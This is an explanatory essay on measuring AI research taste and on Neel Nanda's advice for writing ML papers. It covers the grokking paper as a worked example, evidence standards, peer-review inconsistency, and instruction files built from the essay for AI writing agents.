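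Another reader asked what the essay on taste implies for forecasts of AI progress that quantify taste. Forecasters quantify it because a researcher who picks the right experiments needs fewer of them, and so uses less computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this by giving 20 models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and letting them design experiments one after another. A model that matches the best expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste.

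By this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing power and compared only the final scores with the expert's, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Over a year, taste would grow 16-fold at the first rate and less than double at the second, so a forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses. Both rates are for designing and interpreting experiments on a problem someone else chose.

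AI models may be improving more slowly at choosing research problems than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to point the other way. Six models used the literature up to 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what four research communities published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the published work but rarely the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most on their chance of success. The two results may be compatible, because working on popular topics doesn't require a good sense of which questions matter. The fields and standards of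 comparison also differ. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) doesn't treat human choices as correct, so it can report only what models prefer (often scaling up or generalising a result), not whether they are right.

Models also fall short on the everyday work of a research group. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Such work takes skills besides taste, so the result doesn't show how much poor judgement contributed to the models' shortfall.

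If Nanda is right that the parts of taste develop at different speeds, a forecast shouldn't use one number for all of them. A forecaster can use a multiplier measured on fixed problems to estimate how much faster AI might run experiments, but faster experiments wouldn't correct a lab's choice of the wrong problem.

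## Writing the paper

Nanda thinks researchers also need taste to decide what to report. Projects usually end with a mess of results, dead ends and unsolved puzzles, and readers will remember a few sentences of it at most. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he tells researchers to choose those sentences deliberately. He calls the result a narrative, meaning one to three specific claims on a common theme, with the evidence for them and a reason to care.

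### From findings to claims

Nanda advises researchers to begin by listing everything they have learned. For each item, they ask whether they would be comfortable defending it, why anyone else would care, and what was hard about getting it. He also suggests showing the findings to someone and asking which are the most interesting. Researchers are ready to write when the list contains an insight they could explain to an outsider. He admits that beginners find this hard to judge, and advises them to pick projects with an obvious narrative, such as showing that a new method beats the best existing one on a standard measure.

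Nanda wants researchers to check that their results are correct before they start writing, ideally by reimplementing the critical experiments in a different way. He says they should verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them.

Researchers should then compress the project into its claims, a brief reason why each matters, and one to three key experiments per claim. To do this, they can describe the project aloud and ask the listener to repeat it back, plan a talk, or have a language model summarise their notes. After each attempt, they look for what is missing or misleading. Most of the remaining material goes into an appendix or is cut.

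The wording of a claim has to match its evidence. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it generally happens takes evidence from a wide range of settings. A researcher with less evidence can limit the claim to particular situations or call the evidence suggestive. Nanda also mentions claims that something is always true, but only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing guarantee in deep learning.

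Next, Nanda tells researchers to assume there is a mistake in their case and look for it, and to ask how the claim could be wrong even if the evidence is right. If they find a possible flaw, they should run an experiment to test it. By now they also know which kind of evidence is most convincing, so it may be worth running one more decisive experiment or repeating an old one on more models.

### The grokking paper

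Nanda's worked example is his own paper on grokking, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite abruptly, starts getting unseen examples right. The paper studies small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so that totals wrap around after 112. A network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs soon got all of those right, but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to do well on the rest.

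Their first claim was that they had fully reverse-engineered the network. It turns the inputs a and b into angles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of terms of this form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The main network used five values of k, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, so a + b − c is 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and each cosine has its maximum value of 1. If the five terms count equally, the right answer scores 5, and the neighbouring answer 8 scores about −2 because most of its cosines are negative.

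Several kinds of evidence supported this claim. The weights and activations had regular wave patterns, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any key frequency from the output seriously hurt the network's performance, while keeping only the key frequencies cut its error by 70%. This fits Nanda's advice to find lines of evidence so different that the result of one doesn't predict the result of another.

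The second claim was that the mechanism forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement. To show this, the team measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the key frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it depended on them increasingly, although its error on unseen pairs stayed flat. That error dropped only in the next 4,600 epochs, as training removed the memorised solution.

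Few readers knew what it meant to reverse-engineer a network from its weights, and the team had no standard methods to point to, so they had to explain why their evidence was believable. They also had to explain grokking, which other researchers had discovered, without taking credit for it. Nanda says the project was more like two papers squeezed into one page limit. The idea that united them, progress measures (quantities that change smoothly before behaviour changes suddenly), came from his co-author Jacob Steinhardt, who helped distil the results. Steinhardt's contribution is a good argument for asking other people what a project is about.

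The narrative seems to have lasted, since *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability, summarises the paper with much the same two claims.

### Standards of evidence

A baseline is an existing or simpler method to compare a new one against. Without one, decent results show only that a method works at all, but readers want to know whether to use it. Nanda wants researchers to tune the baseline seriously, because they naturally put more effort into their own technique. He thinks interpretability papers are especially prone to neglecting this. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper*, computer vision researcher Michael Black recommends testing a simple baseline first, since it may be hard to beat.

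If a new method makes several changes at once, an ablation study removes one at a time. Suppose three changes together raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, and removing each in turn gives 80%, 71% and 79%. The second change seems to account for nearly all of the gain. The researcher should still test it alone, because each of the other two might make up for the other's absence.

Striking examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Nanda wants papers to include randomly chosen ones too, unless the claim is only that something can happen. He also asks researchers to keep track of which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards. A confirmed prediction is more impressive than an explanation made afterwards, though his experience with group multiplication showed that a prediction can come true for the wrong reason.

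Nanda thinks the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 is too lenient. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In exploratory work, he would doubt any result with a p-value of 0.001 or higher, because the researcher could have tested a vast number of hypotheses.

To see why the threshold matters, suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas and 100 of them are true. Power is the chance that a study detects a true effect.

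| Result | True ideas | False ideas | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, with 80% power | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| p between 0.01 and 0.05, in the same studies | about 21 | 36 | about 37% |
| p below 0.001, with 50% power | 50 | 0.9 | 98% |

The second row shows why Nanda distrusts papers whose main finding is only just significant. Most true effects in these studies would give a smaller p-value. However, half of the true ideas fail to meet the stricter threshold. The share of significant results that are true also depends on how plausible the ideas were to begin with. If half of the ideas were true, 94% of results below 0.05 would be true.

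The replication rates Nanda cites to support his view are correct. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 findings from four replication projects. About 74% of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. Nanda describes the findings as psychology, but 39 came from projects in experimental economics and social science. Some failed replications may have missed real effects, because two of the projects had limited power. The data support a stricter threshold than 0.05, but Gordon and colleagues did not test 0.001 and included no machine learning. Nanda says that significance tests are fairly rare in ML.

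### From claims to a draft

Once the claims hold up, Nanda expands them in stages. The bullet points become an outline of the introduction, then an outline of the whole paper. Draft figures, full prose and repeated editing follow. He wants feedback at each stage, and says he can comment on an outline much faster than on eight pages of dense prose. People without a mentor can swap papers with someone else who is writing one. Outside readers matter because someone who has spent months on a project can't easily tell what a newcomer won't understand.

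He is most specific about the abstract. His plan is below, next to what his team did in the grokking paper two years earlier.

| Sentence | Nanda's plan | The grokking abstract |
|---|---|---|
| First | Something uncontroversial that shows which part of ML the paper is about | Networks often gain new abilities suddenly |
| Second | A problem or an unknown | Measures that change smoothly could help explain this |
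| Third | The main contribution and why it is exciting | Reverse-engineering a network can reveal such measures |
| Fourth (optional) | Details or definitions needed to understand the claim | The case study is grokking in networks that learn modular addition |
| Next few | One piece of evidence or further claim each, with a concrete result if possible | The algorithm, the ablations and the phases of training |
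| Last one or two | Why it matters, and how strong the evidence is | Grokking is gradual underneath |

The older abstract fits fairly well, but it contains no measured result and no indication of how far the findings might apply beyond these small networks.

The introduction covers the same material at greater length and ends with a bulleted list of contributions. For each figure, the researcher decides what readers should learn from it and writes a caption that ideally makes sense without the main text. When outlining the body, Nanda asks what would go wrong if he cut each part, and cuts it if he has no good answer.

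Nanda recommends switching to writing a month before a conference deadline. He also suggests, half jokingly, spending equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, or about a week each. His reason is that far more people read the abstract than the full paper, so readers spend about the same total time on each of the four parts. The same reasoning would give the title an equal share, but he hasn't worked out how to spend 20% of his time on a title.

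Black would start writing earlier. He tells students they can write an introduction before they have any results, because this organises their thoughts. He says the worst mistake is leaving the writing until the day of the deadline.

### Does a narrative invite overclaiming?

A researcher looking for a good story has a reason to ignore results that spoil it. Nanda acknowledges this temptation and advises researchers to try to refute their case before writing and to state its limitations openly. He thinks the researchers whose opinions matter most can see through hype anyway. A narrative of a few precise claims also gives critics something definite to test, which a loose collection of findings may not.

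These remedies must be applied by the same person who wants the story to be true, and even careful researchers can overclaim. In a mild example, the team behind the grokking paper wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm, although about 15% of the neurons didn't meet their standard for fitting the simple description. They were more careful elsewhere, noting that their measures applied only to small networks on one task and couldn't predict when grokking would happen.

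Other writers argue more strongly for a simple story. In *How to win a best paper award*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026) says a paper should have exactly one idea, because readers given several will remember none. Black also recommends one story, built by repeating a pattern of goal, problem and solution. The grokking paper suggests that a paper can work with two claims if the second builds on the first.

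Carlini also tells researchers to give the clean version of the result in the abstract without hedging, as long as it is true. This is compatible with Nanda's advice if researchers narrow a broad claim instead of adding "may" to it. Before starting a project, Carlini writes the conclusion he would reach if everything went perfectly, and he drops the project if that conclusion would only repeat the results. This quickly rules out unimportant work, but it seems riskier than his advice on abstracts because it gives the researcher an outcome to hope for.

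### Conclusions and related work

Nanda finds conclusions "often kind of useless" because a good introduction already serves their purpose. Carlini also thinks most are bad, but he would improve them, because a reader who has just worked through the technical details is ready for a more direct answer to "so what?" than the introduction could give. His argument is stronger for a paper with a surprising implication than for one that slightly improves a benchmark score.

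Nanda complains about having to cite minor papers out of politeness or to look diligent. In the introduction, he compares his paper with the most similar work, and he usually puts the related-work section near the end. Black also dislikes lists of citations, but he thinks a good related-work section can help a paper last. Such a section groups earlier work by theme, explains what each group got right and missed, and traces ideas back further than the last few years.

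The better choice probably depends on the reader, since specialists mainly need to know what is new and newcomers benefit from the history. Carlini's experience favours Black's view. He attributes the influence of one of his papers mostly to its clear explanation of the problem, because better methods have since appeared.

### Novelty and peer review

Conferences usually expect papers to be novel. Nanda would judge novelty by whether a paper should change the probabilities readers assign to things they care about. By this standard, a careful replication of a shaky result is novel, and so is the failure of a promising idea. A standard method that works in a standard setting isn't, because he expected it to work. He thinks many reviewers prefer flashier work, which rewards ambitious but poorly supported claims.

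Carlini instead asks how many months would have passed before someone else did the work equally well. This test favours originality, but it doesn't necessarily exclude a replication that nobody else would have bothered to do. Nanda's test also excludes some replications, since confirming what everyone already believes changes few probabilities. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes giving critical work its own track at conferences.

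Nanda wants authors to be very clear about what is new, whatever reviewers prefer. In his Othello paper, for example, he could take credit for the linear probes but not for the earlier discovery that the model represents the board.

Nanda says that experiments have demonstrated reviewers' biases, and he points to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but the organisers there measured inconsistency. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses 882 randomly chosen submissions from 2021, each reviewed by two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

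The two sets of committees agreed even less on the best papers. One set picked 29 for special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the split decisions, and in 48% of the responses, members said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed.

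None of this shows that reviewers favour novelty. If both committees shared that bias, they would tend to agree, and the experiment couldn't detect it. Nanda may still be right about the bias, but he needs other evidence.

The inconsistency doesn't seem to be new. In 2014, NeurIPS committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to estimate disagreement at ICLR, another major conference, at 20 to 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

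Nanda advises his scholars to do the best science they can for most of the project, then package it for reviewers near the end. If the packaging makes the paper worse, they can undo those changes before posting it online. This works well for changes to framing or length, but helps less if reviewers consider the whole question unoriginal, so a student who badly needs a publication may have to think about reviewers when choosing the problem. The NeurIPS results suggest that one rejection is a poor reason to abandon a paper. Carlini says most of his award-winning papers were rejected at least once, one of them four times.

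### Instructions for AI writing agents

Nanda wrote that the best papers often apply very simple techniques carefully. One reader asked for examples, and Nanda's own Othello result would be a reasonable one.

Other people have turned the essay into instructions for AI agents. In January 2026, the GitHub user max-andr (2026) combined it with advice from three other researchers in *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude. *AI Paper Writing* is based on Nanda's essay alone. Orchestra Research's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences* lists him first among five researchers whose writing philosophy it uses. A related set of instructions, Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, comes installed by default with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

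The condensed file by max-andr changes Nanda's advice. It keeps his types of claim, including hedged ones, but also includes a rule that authors should almost always drop hedge words. An agent that followed this rule too eagerly could turn a tentative finding into a firm one. The file also omits Nanda's stage-by-stage process and his warning about drafts written by models.

That warning is fairly narrow. Nanda recommends language models for finding earlier work and summarising notes. He also says someone with writer's block can ask one for a first draft, which may contain a good idea or be bad enough to provoke them into writing their own. But he tells them not to just copy it into the paper. Orchestra Research, by contrast, says Claude "should be proactive in delivering drafts" and that work typically starts from a project's repository.

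Black accepts help with grammar but doesn't want ChatGPT to do the writing, because he finds its prose verbose and lacking in insight. One Columbia University research group's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires members to write all first drafts of papers without AI, and to know their work well enough to answer a reasonable follow-up question without asking an assistant.

Better models may overcome Black's objection to the prose. But Nanda has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up, and better models wouldn't remove that reason to write. A researcher who chose the claims, tested them and wrote the outline before an agent drafted the text would already have done much of that thinking, but one who handed over a repository and asked for a paper might never do it.
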